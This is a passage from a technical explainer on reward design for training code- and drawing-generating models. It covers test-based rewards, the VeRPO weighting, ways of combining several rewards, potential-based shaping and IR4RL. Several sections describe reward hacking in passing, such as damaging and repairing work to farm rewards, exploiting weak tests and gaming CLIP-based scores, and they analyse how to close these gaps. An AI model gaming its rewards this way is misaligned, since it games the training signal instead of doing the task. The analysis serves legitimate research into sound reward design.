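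With the original tests, the model received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other version. On new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 on the gap. The weak original tests inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to performance.

One reason may be that the model mostly repeated mistakes it already made before training. The runs also lasted only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might do worse. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which planting persistent errors sometimes made training collapse.

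The larger test set had faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Others failed because a test rejected correct code, used an input that the task didn't allow, or ran out of time. So adding tests can stop a reward function from rewarding wrong programs but make it penalize correct ones.

A check before training can find the tasks likely to give false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. This share predicted which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

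### Measuring speed

The same program can take a different amount of time on each run. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, started from contest problems whose tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. They ranked programs by speed against human solutions to the same problem. When they reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, the ranks moved by 41 percentage points on average.

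They therefore wrote tests with larger inputs, kept problems whose new tests covered a wide range of running times, and timed programs on separate machines. The table compares three rewards used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Correctness and average running time | 43.1% | 21.7% |
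| Correctness and a top-30% speed rank | about the same as the first row | 31.3% |

Only correct programs could earn the reward for running time, yet training with it still lowered correctness. Rewarding a program's rank by running time worked much better. One likely reason is that a rank means the same on every problem, whereas a running time of one second may be fast for one problem and slow for another.

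### All tests or a share of them

The strictest test reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It matches what the user wants, but it gives a program that fails one test in a hundred the same score as an empty file. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, or every one passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on contest problems with this reward, and typically 60–70% of the groups had all-zero advantages.

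Rewarding the share of tests passed produced far fewer silent groups than all-or-nothing rewards. But the resulting model solved 29.41% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 31.61% for the all-or-nothing model. Across five benchmarks, it did worse on three and slightly better on two.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the number of easy tests, meaning tests that more than 80% of the model's programs passed before training. They trained on TACO, a collection of contest problems, and over 90% of the tests were easy on 53% of its problems. When all tests have equal weight, a program gains more by passing a few extra easy tests than by passing the one test that requires a better algorithm.

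### VeRPO step by step

The VeRPO method gives less weight to tests that are easy or numerous. The model has up to four turns, and each problem gets ten runs.

1. The evaluator runs every program from every turn on every test. The pass rate $\rho_j$ is the share of these programs that pass test $j$.
2. The method estimates how many tests have a pass rate close to that of test $j$:

$$\hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

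3. It gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

4. The partial reward for a turn is the total weight of the tests its program passes. Subtracting the average over all turns in the group gives the turn's advantage, $A^{\text{turn}}$.
5. A run whose last program passes the whole suite also earns $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of turns it took. Other runs earn 0. Subtracting the average over runs gives $A^{\text{run}}$.
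6. Training uses $A = A^{\text{run}} + \beta A^{\text{turn}}$ for each turn.

$b$ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar, $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the decay $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls as a test gets easier. The experiments used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so success on the first turn earned 0.95 and success on the fourth earned 0.81.

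Suppose a problem has nine easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.9, and one hard test with a pass rate of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a small $b$, each easy test has a weight of $e^{-0.9}/9 = 0.045$ and the hard test has a weight of $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$. The group's average score is the sum of each test's weight times its pass rate. This is 0.82 for the share of tests passed and 0.46 for the corrected score.

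| Program | Share of tests passed | Advantage | Corrected score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only the nine easy tests | 0.90 | +0.08 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Passes the hard test and seven easy ones | 0.80 | −0.02 | 1.22 | +0.76 |

Under the share of tests passed, training would discourage the program that solved the hard case. The corrected weights reverse this.

Giving easy tests less weight may not be enough without also correcting for how many there are. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and ten hard tests with a pass rate of 0.20. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. With $\alpha = 2$ and no correction for the number of tests of each kind, the first program scores 13.5 and the second 10.8. With the correction, the first scores 0.13 and the second 0.41.

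The next table gives success rates on Codeforces for different parts of the method.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, standard GRPO | 31.61% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty only | 35.23% |
| Corrected weights | 37.62% |
| VeRPO's whole-suite reward alone | 34.68% |
| Share of tests passed, plus whole-suite reward | 35.75% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44% |

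The full VeRPO method gains 8.83 points over standard GRPO. About three of those points don't depend on partial rewards, since VeRPO's whole-suite reward alone reaches 34.68%. This reward differs from the GRPO version in that it favours quick success and omits the division by the standard deviation. Codeforces also showed the largest gain. The average gain over six benchmarks was 3.12 points with up to four turns and 1.26 points with a single attempt.

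VeRPO depends on its hard tests being right. A test with a wrong expected answer has a low pass rate, so it gets a high weight, and a program that produces that answer gets a large reward. The whole-suite reward doesn't correct this, because passing the whole suite requires the same wrong answer.

### Combining several signals

A designer may also want programs to be fast and short. The usual method is to combine these goals with test results in a weighted sum, which can rank a broken program above a working one. In this example, the share of tests passed has a weight of 0.6, and speed and shortness have weights of 0.2 each.

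| Program | Share of tests passed | Speed | Brevity | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, but slow and long | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Broken, but fast and short | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

A gate sets a reward signal to zero unless some condition holds. Here, speed and brevity count only if every test passes, so a working program takes priority over a fast or short one. Kevin's score also gates speed, rewarding it only in correct kernels.

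Lowering a reward's weight is often a poor substitute for a gate, which grants the reward only when another condition is met. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to be brief first because that was easier, and correctness suffered. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often it exceeded the limit. They then rewarded brevity only in correct answers. With standard GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

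The drawback of a gate is that it removes differences among the programs that fail the condition. If no attempt passes every test, the gated signals are the same for a fast program that nearly passes as for a slow one.

Strict priority compares programs by correctness first and uses the other signals only to break ties. A weighted sum can do this if the other signals have small enough weights. With $n$ tests, the smallest difference in the share passed is $1/n$, so if the share has a weight of 1 and the other signals lie between 0 and 1, their weights must add up to less than $1/n$, which is 0.01 for 100 tests. If every program in a group passes every test, the rewards differ only in these other signals, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales those small differences up to a standard deviation of 1, along with any noise in the timing.

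Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, enforce a looser priority in a method called PAPO. They compute one advantage for the main goal, $A_{\text{main}}$, and another for the secondary goal, $A_{\text{extra}}$. If the two have the same sign, PAPO adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the second. If they conflict, it uses

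$$A = A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{extra}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is always positive, so the secondary goal can shrink the main advantage but can't reverse it. If a broken program has a main advantage of −0.5 and a secondary one of +1.5, then with $\alpha = 1$, plain addition gives +1.0 and reinforces it, while PAPO gives about −0.002. A final normalization may shift the values, but a program with a positive main advantage still ranks above one with a negative main advantage.

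### Normalising before or after adding

GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then normalizes the total. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i^{\text{after}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_{i,k}-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i^{\text{before}} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is reward $k$ of attempt $i$, with weight $w_k$. The first formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the totals, and the second uses each reward's own mean and standard deviation. GDPO then normalizes the sums again across the whole training batch.

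Normalizing first keeps more information. Suppose a group has two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage whether it beats the other on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for both as for one.

Normalizing each reward separately before adding them can overturn the designer's priorities. In a group of 16 attempts, suppose eight are correct and only one, a broken program, is short. Correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.6. In the plain sum, a long working program scores 1.0 and the short broken one scores 0.6. After separate normalization, being correct raises a program's score by 2.0 and being short raises it by 2.48, so the broken program ranks first. Brevity gains more because normalization divides each reward by its standard deviation, which is smaller when success is rare.

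Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* that a reward contributes nothing in groups where all attempts earn the same amount of it. If correctness varies in 20% of groups and format in 80%, format has four times as much total influence, measured by squared advantages. Their method, DARA, would multiply the correctness signal by $\sqrt{0.8/0.2} = 2$ in this case.

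Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, consider rewards that rise and fall together, often because they share a gate. Adding these rewards counts their common part several times. The paper's method, WAS-PO, removes the correlation before adding, but this can give a reward a negative effective weight. For two rewards with assigned weights $a > b$, the effective weight of the second becomes negative if the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. In a mathematics experiment with assigned weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold was 0.55 and the correlation began near 0.98. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the model learned to avoid the requested format.

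The table compares accuracy after training. Scores from different studies aren't comparable because the tests differ.

| Study and task | GRPO | GDPO | Study's other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls, 1.5B model | 30.2% | 32.8% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, tool calls, 1.5B model | 48.5% | 50.4% | DARA 51.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, tool calls, 3B model | 52.6% | 53.7% | DARA 54.2% |
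| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics, 8B model | 51.0% | 50.9% | PAPO 59.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues, tool use, 8B model | 87.7% | 86.9% | PAPO 89.9% |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calls, two rewards | 47.9% | 47.4% | WAS-PO 45.7% |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calls, three rewards | 39.7% | 44.6% | WAS-PO 43.8% |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calls, four rewards | 51.9% | 51.6% | WAS-PO 48.6% |

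GDPO does not consistently outperform GRPO. The gap between them was largest with three rewards, in a setting where GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With three and four rewards, WAS-PO achieved higher training rewards than GDPO but lower accuracy on new tasks, so a rising training reward is weak evidence that a normalization scheme works well. PAPO's result on mathematics stands out, partly because GRPO and GDPO both left the model less accurate than before training, when it scored 53.4%.

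The evidence on dividing by the standard deviation also conflicts. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, their 1.5B model never learned the required format for tool calls. But restoring it in VeRPO lowered success on Codeforces from 40.44% to 38.05%. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead keeps the weighted total but divides it by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards.

Liu and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that also compared GRPO and GDPO on programming. With rewards for the share of tests passed and for brevity in correct programs, GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO's on four sets of problems. Liu and colleagues then added a reward for running without errors. On CodeContests, the share of GDPO's programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed also fell slightly, from 65.8% to 65.6%, and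 it fell on the other three sets as well. When Kevin's designers rewarded kernels for compiling, their model also learned to write programs that ran, but it did not get better at writing correct ones.

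## Rewarding the change from one state to the next

A program's score includes what the model got right on earlier turns, so the third lighthouse picture earns 0.40 despite being worse than the second. Rewarding the change in score isolates what each turn contributed. A blank canvas scores 0, so the scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70 give rewards of 0.20, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.30. These rewards add up to the final score of 0.70.

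### Why losses must count

A negative reward for the third turn may seem harsh, since bold edits often fail before they succeed. The table compares the plain change with two rewards that are never negative.

| Reward | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gains only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Gains over the best score so far | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

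Rewarding only gains gives the model a total reward of 0.80 for a picture that scores 0.70, because the model receives 0.10 for repairing its own damage. In a longer loop, the model could increase its reward by repeatedly damaging and repairing the picture. With the picture at 0.70, the model could delete the tower, which lowers the score to 0.30, and restore it on the next turn for a reward of 0.40. Ten turns of this would give a total reward of 2.00, while perfecting the picture would give only 0.30.

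Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Rewarding only new best scores closes this gap, since damaging a picture can't raise the best score. In the lighthouse run, it gives the same total reward as the plain change because the last picture was also the best. If the fourth picture had scored 0.45, the rewards for changes would have totaled 0.45 and the rewards for new bests 0.50. Rewarding new bests therefore suits a loop that returns its best picture. If the loop returns its last picture instead, rewarding the plain change fits better.

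*TCPO* (2026) points out that the difference between neighbouring scores doesn't show whether a turn beat the best score so far, or whether a turn without improvement later proved useful. After the run ends, TCPO computes each turn's advantage from three comparisons, so it belongs with the rules for spreading credit across whole turns.

### The theorem on potentials

Rewarding changes in score is a special case of potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding an extra reward to the task's own reward to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

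$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $\Phi$ is the potential, which assigns a number to every state, $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Every policy that is best under the reward $r + F$ is also best under $r$, and vice versa.

They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

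The proof depends on a cancellation. Over two steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_1)$$

The potential of the middle state appears once with a plus sign, when the model arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer run, so over $T$ steps

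$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

Only the terms for the first and last states remain in the sum. The model's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_1)$, because the run starts in $s_1$. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last state's term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

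The discount factor in front of the next potential is necessary. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward is the plain change in score. A model that improves a picture from 0.40 to 0.50 and then returns it to 0.40 earns 0.10 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.01, and it can repeat this indefinitely. With the theorem's formula, the two turns earn 0.05 and −0.14, for a discounted total of −0.076, the same as leaving the picture at 0.40 for two turns. At the common setting of $\gamma = 1$, the two formulas are identical.

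For individual actions, the theorem gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, and $Q'$ is the same return with shaping. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, so nearly best policies also remain nearly best. The value of the state falls by $\Phi(s)$ as well, so the advantage, which is the difference between the two, stays the same.

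If a trainer knew the exact advantages, shaping would make no difference. It can help in practice because the trainer has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, because the shaped reward for a step then equals, on average, the advantage of the action. A good action gets about zero, and a bad one gets a penalty immediately instead of at the end of the run.

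Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one given none but started with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience later corrects. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't keep a table of values, so the result is only a guide to intuition here.

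### Why the final potential must be zero

A code loop ends after a few turns, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1})$ doesn't vanish, and the model's actions help determine its value. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the previous state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, respectively. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.10, the worse final state gets the larger shaped reward.

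Grześ shows that setting the potential of the state where the run stops to zero is enough to solve this. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential the model has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end could have the same misleading potentials.

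This rule also justifies using changes in the lighthouse scores as a reward. Those changes are the reward it produces when the outcome reward is the final score, the potential is the current score, and the final potential is zero.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Potential before the turn | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
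| Potential after the turn | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Shaping reward | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Outcome plus shaping | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row is the change in score. Rewarding changes is therefore the same as adding a potential-based term to the outcome reward, so it favours the same policies as the outcome reward alone.

The rule matters most when the potential and the outcome reward come from different evaluators. Suppose a user rates the final picture and a vision model supplies the potential. One picture gets 0.70 from the user and 0.30 from the vision model, and another gets 0.50 and 0.90. If the final potential stays in the sum, the totals are 1.00 and 1.40, so training favours the picture the user likes less. With a final potential of zero, the totals are 0.70 and 0.50.

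### Potentials from language and vision models

A potential can be wrong without changing the best policy, which makes shaping a relatively safe way to use an unreliable judge. Suppose the potential comes from a vision model that overrates pictures with words in them, and the lighthouse model writes "lighthouse" across the canvas on its third turn. The potential rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the turn earns 0.30. But the model loses that 0.30 later, either when it removes the word or when the run ends and the potential drops to zero. Adding the word therefore earns nothing overall unless it also raises the final evaluator's score.

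*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a language model that splits a task into subgoals and scores progress towards each. The paper compares all four fixed policies in a three-state problem using four potentials, one of which was designed to mislead and had values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. The same policy came out best each time. This confirms the algebra in one small case, but the test involved no learning, and a bad potential can still slow learning.

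Their figures also suggest that they didn't set the final potential to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the return fell from 0.90 to 0.71, which matches 0.90 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the goal. Leaving the final potential nonzero didn't change the best policy in a problem with only one goal, but it could in a problem like Grześ's.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested the idea on simulated robot arms with their method, VLM-PBRS. The task reward was 1 when an object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

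1. The robot collects images while it practises.
2. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. A second network learns to give higher scores to the preferred images.
4. The method scales these scores to lie between 0 and 0.9 and uses them as the potential, with zero at the end of a run. Keeping them below 1 means that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward.
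5. The robot trains on the task reward plus the shaping reward, and the cycle repeats.

The judge chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Always picking the same side would have been correct 49.5% of the time. On four of the seven tasks, the judge chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons.

VLM-PBRS still learned faster than training on the task reward alone in the five tasks where the judge did better than chance, and it did slightly better in the other two. Müller and Kudenko also tested a method that adds the learned scores directly to the task reward. It did about as well as VLM-PBRS on two tasks, but it interfered with learning on three others, and it could settle on worse policies.

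They also replaced the judge with correct labels and flipped a fixed share of them. Training was clearly faster when at least 60% of the labels were right. When most labels were wrong, training started more slowly, but the robot learned the task even when every label was wrong. These robot tasks have hundreds of short steps, so the speedup may not carry over to a code loop with four turns, but the protection against a bad judge should, as long as the loop has a reliable final reward.

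Many tasks have no such reward. For these, *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn for how much it raises the model's own support for final answers that appear reliable. Without a correct answer or a verifier, however, the theorem guarantees only that training keeps its original goal, which may be wrong.

### When the guarantee lapses

The potential may ignore part of the state, because the theorem allows any function of the state. If a judge scores only the rendered picture, two programs that draw the same pixels have the same potential, even if one is much easier to revise. The shaping reward then doesn't reflect that difference, but the best policy stays the same. Müller and Kudenko's judge had a similar limitation, because a flat image from a fixed camera can't show everything about a robot's position.

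A potential that depends on something outside the state causes more trouble. Suppose the judge marks down ideas repeated from earlier drafts, but the state summary omits those drafts. The intermediate terms still cancel over a whole run, but the policy can't predict the reward for a single turn, the same problem as when the summary omitted the best score. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the guarantee to a state enlarged to include everything the potential depends on.

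Training the potential alongside the policy creates another risk. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change during training if the shaping reward has the form

$$F_k = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

where $k$ numbers the versions of the potential. In other words, the evaluator has to use the same number for a state when the model arrives there and when it leaves. Suppose the second lighthouse picture scores 0.50 on arrival, and an updated judge then scores it at 0.60. If the evaluator subtracts 0.60 on the third turn, the run loses 0.10 for reasons unrelated to the model's work. Storing the first score and reusing it prevents this.

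The algorithm by Hounwanou and colleagues breaks this rule whenever the subgoal changes, because it scores the arrival at a state against the old subgoal and the departure from it against the new one. If a state scores 0.9 for the subgoal just completed and 0.1 for the next, about 0.8 never cancels and acts as a bonus for completing the subgoal. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

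VLM-PBRS recomputes all its stored rewards each time the potential changes. This keeps each set of rewards consistent. But Bahrpeyma points out that the learner is then trained on a series of different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it handles them. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to predict the length of a text while another model is writing it, recommends training the potential in advance and keeping it fixed.

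The guarantee also requires every change to count toward the reward. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training, the model gives one answer before the code runs and another afterwards. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for using the code is the second score minus the first.

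Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the two scores. The training reward rose quickly at first but ended below that of plain GRPO. They attribute this to the model writing its conclusion early in its reasoning, where the conclusion could raise both scores. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference.

However, a model rewarded for the difference could gain by reasoning badly before it runs the code, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 2, while two right answers earn 0. This is another case of the damage-and-repair problem. A full potential-based reward would cancel the gain by also penalizing the bad first answer. TACO limits the incentive by giving the difference a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

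Finally, the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well neural networks learned, although in theory it should make no difference. The theorem also doesn't cover bonuses in other forms, which include most of those in reward functions written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this about its own bonuses.

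### IR4RL step by step

The change in score can also guide a model within a single program. In *IR4RL*, Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write SVG code that reproduces a target image. Each program draws its shapes one after another, so the unfinished code already contains part of the picture.

1. The model writes a complete program. The method marks every point where a drawing command, such as a line or curve, is finished. About 15% of tokens complete a command.
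2. At each of these points, the method takes the code so far and adds whatever is missing, such as closing tags, so that it becomes a valid file.
3. A renderer turns the file into an image, and the evaluator compares it with the target pixel by pixel. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a blank canvas gets −1.
4. The reward for command $j$ is the change in score, $\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$, where $F_j$ is the score after that command.
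5. The method spreads these changes back over the tokens that came before them:

$$A_t^{\text{process}} = \sum_{j:\,b_j\ge t}\lambda^{\,b_j-t}\,\Delta_j$$

6. It adds the usual GRPO advantage for the finished picture:

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha A_t^{\text{process}}$$

Here $b_j$ is the position of the token that completes command $j$, $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit fades with distance, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the process reward. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a change 7 tokens later counts at 48% of its full value and one 20 tokens later at 12%. A typical command has about 7 tokens, so credit reaches back over roughly three commands.

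Suppose one command draws a stray black shape that lowers the score by 0.05, and the next, also 7 tokens long, draws the sea and raises the score by 0.08. The last token of the stray shape gets −0.05 + 0.48 × 0.08 = −0.012, so the process reward discourages it. With $\lambda = 1$, that token would get +0.03.

Kaduri and colleagues trained OmniSVG-4B, an existing SVG model, on 700 images. The table gives results on the illustrations in the MMSVGBench test set. The DINO score uses a vision model to measure how similar two images are, with higher scores for closer matches. Training rewarded pixel similarity, so the DINO score is a partly independent check.

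| Training | DINO similarity | Average program length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.48 | 11,300 tokens |
| Outcome reward | 92.85 | 5,700 tokens |
| Process reward | 95.89 | 3,500 tokens |
| Both | 97.48 | 2,500 tokens |

The ranking was the same on icons. In a study, 30 participants preferred pictures from the model trained with the combined reward to those from the model trained with the outcome reward in 74% of comparisons. The gap narrowed when each model could produce many candidates and keep the best. So training mostly made good drawings more likely and did less to extend what the model could draw.

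The best settings were $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and a render after every command. Computing the process reward took about half of each training step. When Kaduri and colleagues gave both methods the same training time, the combined reward still reached 97.22 after only 44% of its planned steps.

They also trained a model to write TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. The starting model scored 80.4 for similarity, which rose to 84.2 with the outcome reward and 86.9 with the combined reward. A comparison 30% of the way through training gave 80.9 for the outcome reward, 81.1 for the process reward and 83.8 for both together. The process reward alone was much better than the outcome reward on SVG but hardly better on TikZ, while combining the two helped on both.

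### Whether IR4RL preserves the best policy

Kaduri and colleagues justify the method with the theorem on potentials, using the score of the partial picture as the potential. With $\lambda = 1$, the changes from token $t$ onward add up to

$$A_t^{\text{process}} = R - F_{\text{before }t}$$

where $R$ is the score of the finished picture and $F_{\text{before }t}$ is the latest score before the token. The token can't affect an earlier score, so that score acts only as a baseline. What remains is $R$, which the outcome reward already uses.

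The final potential here is $R$ instead of zero, so IR4RL doesn't meet Grześ's condition. This is harmless because the leftover term is the outcome reward again. Leaving aside GRPO's normalization, the model maximizes $(1+\alpha)R$, which ranks pictures in the same order as $R$. The argument would fail if one evaluator scored the partial pictures and another scored the final picture.

With $\lambda$ below 1, the intermediate scores no longer cancel, and Kaduri and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee breaks. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the variance of each token's credit by giving less weight to later changes, many of which have little to do with that token. But it also adds bias, because the credit undercounts effects that appear much later. Suppose a dark background lowers the score by 0.05, and 60 tokens later the details drawn on it raise the score by 0.20. With $\lambda = 1$, the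 background gets a credit of +0.15 from these changes. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the later gain almost disappears and the background gets about −0.05, so only the outcome reward encourages the model to draw it.

The best results therefore came from a version without the guarantee. The version with the guarantee still beat the outcome reward alone, and since both have the same goal, that improvement must come from better estimates of credit. The further gain at $\lambda = 0.9$ may come from less noise, a slightly different goal, or both. Kaduri and colleagues suggest that fading credit favours early visual progress and so encourages shorter programs. If so, the goal has changed in a way that most users would welcome. Adding a direct length penalty to the outcome reward gave worse pictures than IR4RL at every penalty strength they tried.

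In a loop like the lighthouse's, a designer can more safely give each step credit for every later change, because there are only four changes to add up instead of hundreds.

### Programs that don't work until they are finished

IR4RL requires unfinished programs to run and produce output the evaluator can compare with the target. Drawing code meets this requirement well, but many other programs don't. A half-written sorting function usually returns nothing useful, even after the method adds the missing syntax. It fails every test until the last line is in place, so its score doesn't change before then and the process reward adds nothing to the outcome reward. Rewarding changes between turns avoids this problem because each turn ends with a complete program.

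Formal proofs are an intermediate case. A proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of an unfinished proof, but a valid step may still lead nowhere. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) describe an ideal potential that rises with each valid step and collapses at the first error. Computing it would require the true value of every partial proof, which they don't have, so they use it as a model of good credit assignment and claim no guarantee.

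## Scoring creative work that has no tests

IR4RL could score half-finished drawings because it had a target picture to compare them with. A user who asks for a drawing of a lighthouse supplies only a brief. A striped tower at noon and a ruined one in a storm could both be excellent, and two people may disagree about which is better. Without a target to measure error against, the reward function needs some proxy for taste.

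| Source of reward | What the evaluator uses | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | the result and a target | penalizes harmless differences, and needs a target |
| A model that judges the result | the brief, screenshots or a recording, sometimes the code | has biases, and misses whatever the screenshots don't show |
| A list of criteria | the result and a list of items derived from the brief | misses qualities that aren't on the list |
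| Preferences between pairs | two results for the same brief | depends on the order of the two, and needs many comparisons |

### Similarity to a reference

The simplest measure is the mean squared difference between pixels, but it can reward the wrong copy. Suppose the target tower has black and white stripes of equal width, with black as 0 and white as 1. A copy with the stripes shifted by one stripe is wrong at every pixel of the tower, so its error there is 1. A plain grey tower is off by 0.5 at every pixel, so its error is only 0.25 and it gets a higher reward, even though it has no stripes.

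Many evaluators therefore also compare features, which are lists of numbers that a vision model computes from each image. RefineSVG, by Liu and colleagues, combines pixel error with feature similarity, and sets the feature score to zero below a threshold so that badly wrong pictures get no reward from it. It also rewards short code, because the model had started adding shapes that didn't improve the picture.

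When there is a brief but no target picture, CLIP can compare the text with the image. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* uses this comparison as a reward for drawings made from text. But *RULER* (2026) reports that CLIP and learned aesthetic scores, which were calibrated on natural images, transfer poorly to stylized SVGs and lead to reward hacking when used in training.

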